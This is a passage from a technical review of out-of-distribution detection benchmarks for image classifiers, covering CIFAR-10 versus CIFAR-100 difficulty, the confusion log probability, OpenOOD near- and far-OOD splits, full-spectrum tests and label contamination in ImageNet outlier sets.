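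The datasets' shared origin in Tiny Images probably matters more, because it removes most cues such as sharpness, noise or compression. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, measured one such cue with a score that involves no neural network. They added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

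and rejected images whose total was far from the average for CIFAR-10's training images. A noisy picture has a high total and a smooth one has a low total.

Tack and colleagues used this score to show that a faulty resizing procedure had left artificial noise in two popular outlier sets, resized versions of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes. They built corrected versions and tested both with the smoothness score and with their own detector, CSI. CSI uses a small network, trained from scratch without labels, to distinguish each image from the others and from rotated copies of itself. The AUROCs are percentages, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set.

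| Outlier set | Smoothness score | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.9 | 99.8 |
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5 | 97.6 |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 89.2 |

Scoring images by smoothness alone gives 86 per cent on SVHN but is close to guessing on CIFAR-100. It also fails on the sets with corrected resizing, where CSI scores 7 and 4 points lower than on the originals. The corrected sets contain different pictures, so the resizing may not account for the whole drop. CIFAR-100 is only about a point harder than corrected LSUN. Part of CIFAR-100's reputation as an unusually hard outlier set for CIFAR-10 seems to come from comparison with sets that were too easy.

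### Confusion log probability

Image style gives a detector little help, so it has to rely on what the pictures show. Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability (CLP) to measure how similar two datasets are in content. They considered counting the classes in each dataset, but this ignores how similar the classes look. Distances between raw pixels can only identify nearly identical images.

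To compute the CLP, they merge the two labelled datasets and train $N_e$ classifiers on the merged training set, keeping all the labels. For the CIFAR pair, that makes 110 classes. They use five ResNet-34 networks, and average the probability that the networks give to class $k$ for a test image $x$:

$$c_k(x)=\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{j=1}^{N_e}\hat p^{\,j}(y=k\mid x).$$

They then take the outlier test images $D_{\text{test}}$, add up the probabilities of the in-distribution classes $C_{\text{in}}$ for each image, average over the images and take the logarithm:

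$$\mathrm{CLP}_{C_{\text{in}}}(D_{\text{test}})=\log\!\left(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{test}}}\ \sum_{k\in C_{\text{in}}}c_k(x)\right).$$

The CLP is never above zero. Values close to zero indicate near-OOD data, and large negative values indicate far-OOD data. For example, if the classifiers give three outlier images total in-distribution probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.02, the average is 0.24 and the CLP is its natural log, −1.43.

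Winkens and colleagues computed a CLP for each outlier class and reported the lowest and highest values for each dataset pair. The last column shows these values as probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| In-distribution | Outliers | Range of CLP | Average probability of in-distribution classes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1 to 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06 to 45 |
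| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006 to 0.05 |

All ten CIFAR-10 classes are fairly close to something in CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 classes vary widely in how close they are to CIFAR-10. Leopards resemble cats and dogs, but CIFAR-10 has nothing like an orange or an oak tree. The most distant CIFAR-100 class is hardly closer to CIFAR-10 than the closest digit is. Winkens and colleagues therefore call CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 a mixture of near-OOD and far-OOD.

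The 45 per cent needs careful interpretation because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. If the classifiers were trained on the plain union of the two datasets, an image that fitted "truck" and "pickup truck" equally well should get a probability of about 91 per cent for "truck", because that class has ten times as many training images. Unequal class sizes could therefore explain much of the difference between the highest values in the two directions.

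The averages over whole datasets should not differ much. For an ideal classifier trained on two datasets of equal size, the average confusion is

$$\int\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}\,dx,$$

which stays the same when the datasets swap roles. The average for CIFAR-10's classes is somewhere between 1.1 and 7.4 per cent, so the average for CIFAR-100's classes should be in that range too. No more than 16 of the 100 classes could then reach 45 per cent. Real classifiers only approximate this, but it suggests that most of the confusion with CIFAR-100 comes from a small number of classes.

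The CLP predicts which outliers are hard to detect. When Winkens and colleagues plotted detection scores for each CIFAR-100 class, the classes with high CLPs were the hardest, and on at least one of them an ordinary classifier did worse than guessing. They propose contrastive training, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image and separate them from all other images, so it keeps features that the class labels alone would not require. This improved detection by 18 points for outliers with a CLP between −5 and 0, more than for distant ones. But the CLP depends on the classifiers used to compute it. Stronger networks would confuse the classes less, so the same datasets would look further apart.

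### A few difficult class pairs

Tack and colleagues trained CSI on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it against each of the other nine, which gives 90 ordered pairs of classes. The average was 94.3 per cent, and only seven pairs scored below 80.

| Training class | Outlier class | AUROC (per cent) | AUROC with roles reversed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 67.0 | 90.3 |
| Deer | Horse | 69.0 | 94.2 |
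| Truck | Automobile | 72.3 | 95.0 |
| Airplane | Automobile | 74.1 | 99.3 |
| Dog | Horse | 76.6 | 97.4 |
| Cat | Horse | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| Airplane | Ship | 79.6 | 96.6 |

These seven pairs make up 8 per cent of the total but account for about 36 per cent of the points lost across the matrix. The other 83 average 96 per cent. The matrix doesn't directly measure CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because all its classes come from one dataset, but it shows that an unremarkable average can hide a few pairs with very poor scores.

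Some of the seven pairs are unsurprising, such as cats and dogs, while others, such as airplanes and automobiles, are less obvious. Similarity can't fully explain any of them, because all seven are easy when the two classes swap roles. A detector trained on automobiles scores 95 per cent at rejecting trucks, but one trained on trucks scores only 72 per cent at rejecting automobiles.

### Why direction matters

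Detection scores on the two CIFAR pairs are higher when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set than when CIFAR-100 is. Winkens and colleagues' method scored 92.9 per cent with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and 78.3 per cent with CIFAR-100. On Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD sets, which include Tiny ImageNet, maximum softmax probability (MSP) averages almost 8 points more for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100.

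The difference between the two directions has to come from what detectors learn from each training set, because overlap between the datasets can't explain it. The likelihood ratio has the same AUROC in both directions, and a van that could belong to either dataset is equally ambiguous whichever one is treated as in-distribution.

One likely reason is that 100 classes leave more room for an outlier to fit one of them. Suppose an outlier has a 0.2 per cent chance of landing inside the region that a detector accepts for any given class, independently of the others. With $K$ classes, the chance that at least one of them accepts it is

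$$1-(1-0.002)^K,$$

or 2 per cent for ten classes and 18 per cent for a hundred. Real classes overlap and some are much closer to the outlier than others, so the numbers are only illustrative. The detector also has a tenth as many training images from which to learn the limits of each CIFAR-100 class.

The outliers also differ. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, easy classes such as oranges and oak trees raise the average, but no classes are that easy when the roles are reversed. The one-class experiments show large differences even with a single class on each side and equal numbers of images, so the number of classes explains only part of the gap. A varied class such as "truck" may cover much of the space that a more uniform class such as "automobile" occupies, but not vice versa, though Tack and colleagues did not test this.

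Stronger backbones have narrowed the difference between the two directions. It is 2.3 points with the fine-tuned hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT, compared with almost 15 for Winkens and colleagues.

### How people do on the same images

Fort and colleagues' human score of 96 per cent comes from three sessions in April 2021 in which the researchers tested themselves. A program displayed 20 images at a time, choosing each from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with equal probability. They clicked on every image that seemed to show one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They had the class names but did not study any training images first.

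| Session | Images | AUROC (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 1,140 | 96.14 |
| 25 April | 1,700 | 95.67 |
| 27 April | 940 | 96.03 |

The average human score, weighted by the number of images, is 95.9 per cent. Looking for ten classes instead of 100 makes the task easier, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. It also makes CIFAR-10 the in-distribution set, so the fairest comparison is with the hybrid's 98.5 per cent in the same setup. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, the ViT-L/16 reached 98.0 per cent and the ensemble of ViTs 98.1. All three results are nominally higher than the human score.

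The comparison is less fair than it looks. A click is a yes-or-no answer, whereas a detector gives every image a graded score. If a person accepts a share $h$ of the in-distribution images and a share $f$ of the outliers, and ties count half, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+h-f}{2}.$$

The 95.9 per cent figure is the average accuracy on the two groups, so it means about 4 mistakes in 100. A detector can raise its score by ranking a doubtful in-distribution image slightly above a doubtful outlier, but a person who can only click or not click cannot.

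The normal model can roughly convert between accuracy and AUROC. Someone who is right 95.9 per cent of the time in both groups would have an AUROC of about 99.3 if they could rate their confidence. The hybrid's AUROC of 98.5 corresponds to about 94 per cent correct yes-or-no answers, slightly below the human score. This conversion assumes that people were unsure when they made most of their mistakes. If they were confidently wrong, as they might be about a fox labelled "cat", ratings would not help and the human AUROC would stay at 95.9. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that these detectors outperform people.

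The human estimate has other weaknesses. With 3,780 images, its sampling error is only about 0.3 points, but that doesn't account for differences between people. The subjects also saw no examples of what each CIFAR-10 class includes. Someone who sees only the word "truck" could reasonably click on a pickup truck, whereas a detector trained on CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of the trucks that belong in the class. Practice with labelled examples would probably raise the human score.

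Networks may also be good at recognising what tiny pictures show, since fine-tuning trains them on 50,000 images. The mistakes that Fort and colleagues display support this, because a detector that accepts mislabelled foxes and bus-like vans must be responding to the content of the images. The networks may still be using subtle differences in how the two datasets were collected, since the smoothness result rules out only one simple cue. Researchers could test this by taking new photographs of the same classes, shrinking them to 32×32 and seeing whether the scores stay as high. Without that test, the difference in scoring and the lack of examples seem sufficient to explain why the networks appear to do better.

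### How much of the remaining error is ambiguity

Overlap between classes limits the performance of any model, as Fort and colleagues conclude, but their results with outlier exposure show that the limit is very high. A classifier on the hybrid's features reached 99.67 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 after training on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class. Overlapping definitions and wrong labels can therefore lower the best possible score by no more than about 0.33 points.

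Without any outlier images, the same backbone scored 96.2 per cent, and less than a tenth of the 3.8-point gap to a perfect score can be unavoidable. The ViT-L/16 was 2 points short of perfect, and at most about a sixth of that gap can be unavoidable.

The rest is detector failure in the sense that the images contain enough information to do better, although a detector trained only on CIFAR-100 may not be able to use all of it. If CIFAR-10's vans differ slightly from those in CIFAR-100's bus class, a classifier trained on examples from both can learn the difference, but a detector trained only on CIFAR-100 has no examples to show that the difference matters. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from how the two datasets divide up vehicles, even though the likelihood ratio would classify those images correctly. Nobody can work out the size of that part from the scores alone.

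Winkens and colleagues have some evidence that most errors, at least in networks trained from scratch, do not come from a fixed set of ambiguous images. They trained five networks from different random starts and recorded where each outlier ranked among the in-distribution test images. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, an outlier's rank varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 23 percentage points for ordinary training and 19 for their full method. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the figures were 7 and 2. Images that are hard for every network should tend to rank badly in every run. Variation this large suggests that much depends on which features a network happens to learn, though it isn't conclusive because ambiguous images could also have unstable ranks.

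Ambiguity can account for a larger share of the lost points as scores rise. It can explain at most 0.33 points of the 21.7 that Winkens and colleagues' method lost on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, but up to a third of the one point that a detector scoring 99 per cent loses.

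## Whether near-OOD splits separate detectors better than far-OOD ones

A better detector should score visibly higher on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 if most errors on that pair come from the detector and not from ambiguous images. The improvement may not be visible on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, where scores were close to 99 per cent by 2021. This is the usual argument for near-OOD tests, and Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that research was already moving towards them. Checking the argument requires results for many detectors under the same conditions, which the two versions of OpenOOD provide.

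### How the OpenOOD suites work

Yang and colleagues complained that scores in earlier evaluations were saturated above 99 per cent, that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and that papers preprocessed images differently. They ran 35 methods through nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection. They also removed outlier images that showed known classes. Tiny ImageNet lost 1,207 images when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set and 2,502 when CIFAR-100 was, and Places365 lost 1,305. They ran each method only once because they lacked computing power.

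Zhang and colleagues repeated most experiments with three training runs in version 1.5. They added ImageNet-200 and set aside outliers for tuning, including 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes. They also fixed a flaw in how the first version tested methods that train on extra outliers. It had given these methods the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, whose classes overlapped with those in the test. Version 1.5 instead uses 597 ImageNet classes that are absent from the test sets. Outlier exposure scored 76.4 per cent on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets in the first version and 94.8 in version 1.5. Other settings changed too, but the 18-point rise shows that a method's score can depend heavily on the protocol.

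Twenty of the methods in version 1.5 are post-hoc detectors, which score the outputs or features of an already trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the classifier is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained from scratch. For ImageNet-1K, it is a pretrained ResNet-50. All twenty detectors use the same networks, so differences in their results come from the detectors alone.

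### Measuring how informative a split is

An informative split helps researchers choose between detectors. The best score must leave room below the maximum, and scores must vary much more between detectors than between training runs. The ranking of detectors should also be stable when the dataset or network changes, and should predict how they will do on other kinds of outliers.

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate these measures, but they can be calculated from their table of results. The spread below is the standard deviation among the ten best post-hoc detectors on each split. Some detectors fail outright, such as OpenGAN, which scores 53.7 per cent on CIFAR-10's near sets, and including them would make the spread mostly a measure of how badly the worst detectors do. The run-to-run variation is the median of the ten detectors' standard deviations over three training runs. All figures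 are points of AUROC, except the ratio of spread to variation.

| In-distribution set | Split | Room below 100 | Spread | Variation between runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 9.4 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 19.0 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 17.1 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 16.3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 7.9 |
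| ImageNet-200 | Far | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 21.8 | 1.1 | – | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 4.3 | 2.1 | – | – |

The near splits leave more room for improvement than the far splits in all four cases, but the difference is small for CIFAR-100. It is largest on ImageNet, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose its near sets for their difficulty. The highest achievable score is below 100 wherever an outlier set is contaminated, as SSB-hard is.

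On three of the four in-distribution sets, the best detectors' scores differ more on the far split than on the near split. The near splits' advantage is that their scores vary less between training runs. On CIFAR-100's near sets, the ten best detectors all score between 78.9 and 81.1 per cent, but a typical score changes by only about 0.1 points when the network is retrained. The far scores are noisier even though they average over more datasets.

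By this measure, near splits separate good detectors more reliably. The ratios are rough because three runs give a crude estimate of variation. All the detectors share the same three networks, so some of the variation should cancel when researchers compare detectors directly. ImageNet-1K has only one network, so its larger far-OOD spread can't be compared with run-to-run variation.

### Near and far splits often pick different winners

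A reliable ranking on near-OOD data would be enough if it also held for far-OOD data. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings of $n$ detectors:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The last column leaves out the six detectors that came last on both splits for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

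| In-distribution set | Near vs far ranking, all post-hoc detectors | Near vs far ranking, 14 better detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.42 | −0.13 |

(ImageNet-1K has 19 detectors in the first column, because OpenGAN has no result there.)

Zhang and colleagues plot near-OOD scores against far-OOD scores for ImageNet-1K and conclude that progress on far-OOD sets probably brings progress on near-OOD ones, though more slowly. For the post-hoc detectors, most of that agreement comes from methods that do badly on everything. Among the fourteen a researcher might choose between, the near-OOD and far-OOD rankings are almost unrelated, except on CIFAR-10. With only fourteen detectors, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.28 when there is no true relationship, so a moderate true correlation remains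 possible.

The two rankings can differ widely, as they do for ViM. It combines the classifier's logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. On ImageNet-1K it scores 92.7 per cent on the far sets, third among all post-hoc detectors, but only 72.1 on the near sets, below MSP's 76.0. This is probably because near outliers share most of their visual features with known classes, so they rarely fall outside those main directions.

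To see how well results on smaller datasets predict results on ImageNet-1K, we can compare how the same fourteen detectors rank on each, matching near-OOD rankings with near-OOD rankings and far-OOD with far-OOD.

| Ranking compared with ImageNet-1K's | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Detector rankings on near-OOD splits transfer between datasets no better than rankings on far-OOD splits. ImageNet-200 best predicts the ImageNet-1K rankings on both splits, unsurprisingly, since it has the same outlier sets and a subset of the same classes. CIFAR-10 rankings don't help predict them. ASH, a detector that removes weak activations and rescales the rest, ranks last of the fourteen detectors on both CIFAR-10 splits and first on both ImageNet-1K splits.

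Even with the same in-distribution set, the ranking of detectors on near-OOD data depends on which datasets count as near. In Yang and colleagues' version, the near sets for ImageNet were ImageNet-O, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Species. A nearest-neighbour detector was the best post-hoc method on these sets, and ViM was second. On the near sets in version 1.5, the nearest-neighbour detector came last of the fourteen and ViM second to last. Both versions used a ResNet-50, but differences in implementation may have contributed to the change.

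### What pretrained backbones change

The 19 points of room for improvement on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets come from tests with a small network trained from scratch. With a fine-tuned ViT-L/16, only 2 points remain on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. A suite that is informative for one generation of networks may therefore be close to saturated for the next, however similar its in-distribution and out-of-distribution classes are.

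ImageNet-1K has stayed harder. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that were about 81 per cent accurate at classification, compared with 76 per cent for the ResNet-50, and found no clear improvement in OOD detection. ASH and ReAct (which caps unusually large activations) were the best detectors on the ResNet but did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. Most detectors were designed for convolutional networks, which may be why the transformers' higher accuracy did not clearly improve detection.

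A better training recipe helped more. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised MSP's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K by 1.5 points and ASH's by 4.0, to 82.2 per cent, the highest near-OOD score in the study. ASH's far-OOD score rose by only 0.3 points, to 96.1 per cent, so most of its improvement was visible only on the near-OOD sets.

Using only class names, CLIP clearly beat a supervised network of the same size on the far sets, but its results on the near sets were mixed. DINOv2 with a linear classifier beat the supervised network on both. Only two simple detectors worked with this version of CLIP, so Zhang and colleagues thought it too early to draw a conclusion.

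### Rankings across datasets and networks

The instability was known before either suite existed. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it. None of the three was inherently better across 16 dataset pairs. Using simple artificial datasets, they showed that the best method could depend on the structure of the in-distribution and outlier data. Rankings could also change when there was little training data.

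Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in these changes. They tested 22 detectors on two main backbones, VGG-13 (a convolutional network trained from scratch) and a fine-tuned ViT, with four in-distribution sets. They grouped the outlier sets into near, mid and far by measuring each set's distance from the in-distribution set in CLIP's feature space, rather than dividing them by hand. SVHN was in the mid group for CIFAR but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

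Detectors were ranked, and those with no statistically significant difference from the winner were treated as tied. The scores measure how many wrong decisions remain as a system accepts more inputs, so they aren't directly comparable with AUROC. On the convolutional network, detectors based on logits did best on near outliers, while detectors that use distances to class centres or decision boundaries became more competitive on farther ones. On the ViT, several kinds of detector did well on near outliers. For three of the four in-distribution sets, the winners on the middle group of outliers included a detector that measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct an image's features.

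The usual split into near and far can make detectors look equally good when they have different strengths. For CIFAR-100 with the ViT, eight detectors tied for first place on the combined far group. With three groups, one detector won on the middle group and two others tied for first on the far group.

The near group in this study is not very near by OpenOOD's standards. The outlier sets are all images of scenes, textures or house numbers, and none is a sister dataset like CIFAR-10. They include the resized LSUN images in which Tack and colleagues found artificial noise. The results are better evidence that detector rankings change with distance than that a particular detector is best for closely related classes.

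Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would work well from the network alone. They used eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to pull each class into a tight cluster and space the clusters evenly. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks chose a shortlist of detectors for each ResNet-18. Compared with any fixed detector, the best detector on each shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55 to 80 per cent. But the shortlists had an advantage over a single choice because they contained about eight of the 22 detectors. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists of the same size did about as well. So far, the method seems to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

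### Why far-OOD tests are still needed

Near-OOD tests alone are not enough, because a detector that does well on them can still miss inputs that look obviously foreign to a person. DINOv2 separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than from house numbers, and some detectors that work on natural photographs fail on the much simpler synthetic unit tests released with NINCO.

Training methods in OpenOOD show the same trade-off. The scores below are for CIFAR-100, in per cent.

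| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Best post-hoc detector on each split | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 76.4 | 88.4 |

Outlier exposure easily beats the other methods on the near-OOD sets, but several methods that train without extra outliers beat it on the far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute its near-OOD success to training on outliers that resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Rotation prediction, which also trains the network to recognise how an image has been turned, has the highest far-OOD score in the table but does poorly on the near-OOD sets, so researchers who selected methods on near-OOD scores alone would reject it.

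A saturated far-OOD test can still reveal a method that fails badly, so it is useful even if it doesn't precisely rank the best detectors.

### Full-spectrum tests

The in-distribution images in near-OOD and far-OOD tests are usually all clean, so a detector could do well by rejecting anything unusual, including blurred photos or drawings of known classes. Full-spectrum tests add such images to the in-distribution test set, so the detector has to accept them while rejecting new classes.

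Zhang and colleagues built full-spectrum tests for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K from three existing datasets, without changing the outliers. They sampled 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

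On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lost more than 10 points on the near-OOD sets. MSP fell from 76.0 to 60.8 per cent on the near sets and from 85.2 to 72.3 per cent on the far sets. MOS, which groups classes into broader categories, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9 to 66.2 per cent.

Because AUROC averages over in-distribution images, the result is a weighted average of the scores on clean and shifted images:

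$$A_{\text{full}}=w\,A_{\text{clean}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{shifted}}.$$

Here $w$, the share of clean images, is about one half. For MSP on the near sets, the formula gives an $A_{\text{shifted}}$ of roughly 46 per cent, so a corrupted or restyled image of a known class scores slightly lower, on average, than an image of an unknown class.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a failure, since a person asked to classify dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something new. They are right if the detector's only job is to recognise new classes. But the classifier's accuracy also falls, from 76.2 per cent on clean images to 54.4 on the combined set, which implies that it labels only about a third of the shifted images correctly. Rejecting some of the images it mislabels would protect users from wrong answers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the problem by comparing outliers only with in-distribution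 images that the classifier labels correctly. A full-spectrum test with the same restriction would show whether detectors reject shifted images that the classifier labels correctly.

AugMix also raised the near-OOD score here for SHE, a detector that compares features with stored class patterns, from 61.2 to 69.7 per cent. That is still below the 73.8 per cent SHE scored on the clean test with ordinary training.

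Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made similar tests for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 30 ImageNet classes. They treated one class at a time as in-distribution and added corrupted, flipped, cropped, recoloured or rotated copies of its test images. Several leading detectors, including ones with pretrained features, lost a lot of accuracy. Their generalizability score is the AUROC with the altered images minus the AUROC without them, so zero means the alterations had no effect. The score needs to appear alongside the original AUROC, because a detector that guesses at random would also get zero. Some alterations are also debatable, because a photograph of a cat turned on its side still shows a cat, but a sideways object on a production line may be what an inspector wants to find.

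### A benchmark for large pretrained models

Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) introduced a new benchmark in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* because they believed large pretrained models easily saturate the existing ones. Each test takes its known and unknown classes from the same dataset, so a detector can't separate them by image source.

Their intra-domain tasks use five datasets: surface textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models, and common objects in six visual styles, such as photographs and clip art. They randomly chose about half the classes in each dataset as the known ones, and repeated this three times. In the cross-domain tasks, the known examples come from one or more styles and the test images from another. The detector must accept a known object in a new style and reject an unknown object in that style, which combines a near-OOD test with a full-spectrum one.

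The table gives average AUROCs in per cent. In the cross-domain column, the known examples come in five styles. Every row except the CLIP one uses nearest neighbours.

| Backbone | Intra-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B, frozen | 73.0 | 61.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, frozen | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, average of frozen and fine-tuned weights | 89.1 | 78.6 |
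| CLIP, class names only | – | 81.7 |

CLIP did best across styles because it compared images with the names of known classes, not with the example images, whose style could cause errors. Class names were less useful within a single dataset, where CLIP performed poorly on the labels for textures and aerial images and on fine distinctions between car models. Cappio Borlino and colleagues got much better intra-domain results by using CLIP's image features instead.

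Fine-tuning DINOv2 raised the cross-domain AUROC by 3.5 points but also raised FPR95 from 80.8 to 83.2 per cent, so whether it helped depends on the measure. It separated known and unknown images better on average, but more unknown images passed the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known ones.

The benchmark leaves more room for improvement than a standard far-OOD test, but the difference is smaller than its motivation suggests. Cappio Borlino and colleagues tested a frozen DINOv2 model with ImageNet-1K as the known data and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as the OOD sets. Using distances to class centres, the model averaged 92.5 per cent, which is 7.5 points short of 100, while the best intra-domain score above was 10.9 points short. Some of those 7.5 points are probably due to images of known classes in Places and Textures.

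Fine-tuning DINOv2 also had opposite effects on the two tests. It raised the intra-domain score by almost nine points, but on the far-OOD test the best detector on the fine-tuned model reached 90.4 per cent, about two points below the frozen model's score.

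## What image-by-image checks of ImageNet tests found

A test can look hard because its labels are wrong. Places and Textures are supposed to exclude ImageNet-1K's classes, but many of their images contain them, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image is penalized. To measure how common this is, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets used with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7 per cent of any sample.

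By this standard, 59.5 per cent of the Places images were in-distribution. The share was 41.6 per cent for SSB-hard and 25.6 per cent for Textures, but only 4.9 per cent for OpenImage-O and 2.5 per cent for the iNaturalist plants. With 400 images, each figure has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so sampling error can't explain differences this large.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which known classes get into an outlier set. In categorical contamination, a whole outlier class overlaps with a known one, as the Places class "hayfield" does with the ImageNet class "hay". In incidental contamination, the outlier class is legitimate but the picture also shows a known object, such as a plane in the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Comparing class lists can reveal only categorical contamination. An earlier team had removed four textures that matched ImageNet classes,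 including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20 per cent of the remaining texture images.

### How a better classifier loses points

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a ViT with a weaker ResNet-50, using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the detector. For both networks, the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ImageNet images was a top class probability of 38 per cent. One image labelled an outlier shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, although "pole" is an ImageNet class. The ViT recognised the pole with high confidence, so the detector accepted the image, which counted as an error. The ResNet-50 had low confidence in every class, so its image was rejected and scored as correct.

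Another picture shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognised the oranges and was scored as wrong. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the threshold, so it was again scored as correct.

The pole is a clear labelling mistake, but the flying fox is more debatable. ImageNet-1K has no class for it, and someone who photographs a bat might prefer a warning to the answer "orange". If only the main object counted, this picture would be a fair outlier and the contamination rates would be lower, but ImageNet's own labels don't follow that rule. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that an ImageNet label typically comes from the search query that found the picture and often doesn't match the most prominent object. A classifier trained on these labels has therefore also learned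 to name things in the background.

Contamination also hides differences between detectors. On the Species sample of plant, animal and fungus photographs, removing the contaminated images lowered the ViT's FPR95 by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, improved more on both datasets because more of its recorded errors had been correct decisions. Over 85 per cent of one strong detector's recorded errors on Species were images that did contain a known object.

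Researchers still use some of these sets unchanged. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests a new detector on ImageNet-O and describes the dataset's categories as disjoint from ImageNet's, although about a fifth of its images show ImageNet classes.

### Building SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

SSB-hard is the harder ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Set Recognition*. They wanted outlier classes close in meaning to the known ones. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet's tree of concepts, where "elephant" sits below "mammal". Vaze and colleagues measured the distance between two classes along the tree's branches. For each ImageNet-21K class outside ImageNet-1K, they added up its distances to all 1,000 known classes. They then sorted the candidates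 by this total and chose 1,000 for a hard set and 1,000 for an easy set, with 50,000 images in each.

The total is a crude guide to difficulty. A candidate that is 2 steps from one known class and 14 steps from each of the other 999 has a total of 13,988. A candidate that is 8 steps from every known class has a total of 8,000, so it counts as closer even though it is not close to any of them.

The WordNet tree also misses many real overlaps. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any breed in the tree, but its ImageNet pictures mostly show German shepherds. The benchmark even includes "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class, although ImageNet-1K has "lorikeet" and the overlap is obvious from the names.

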